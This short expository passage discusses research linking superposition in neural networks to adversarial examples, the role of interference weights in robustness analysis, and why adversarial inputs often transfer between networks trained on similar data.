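Gorton and Lewis conclude from their experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. They also think it could in theory explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of, including the difficulty of training networks to resist attacks. The first claim is easier to defend, because models can be vulnerable without superposition. A linear classifier that reads thousands of pixels directly has no overlapping features, but changing every pixel slightly in the most harmful direction can still shift its output greatly. Measuring how much superposition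 contributes requires varying it while keeping the task and the network's accuracy the same.

Even so, the possibility limits what measurements on ordinary text can establish. Removing 149 million virtual weights hardly changed the small transformer's average loss, but an attacker looks for the rare inputs on which such weights matter. Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored when the aim is to understand what a model is trying to do, though they say this needs serious scrutiny. An analysis of robustness against attacks would have to include them.

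Keeping the weights secret may not prevent such attacks. Adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, and Stevinson and colleagues' results with classifiers suggest why. When correlations in the data determine which features overlap, an attacker can train a separate network on similar data, find inputs that exploit its overlaps, and expect the target to have many of the same overlaps.
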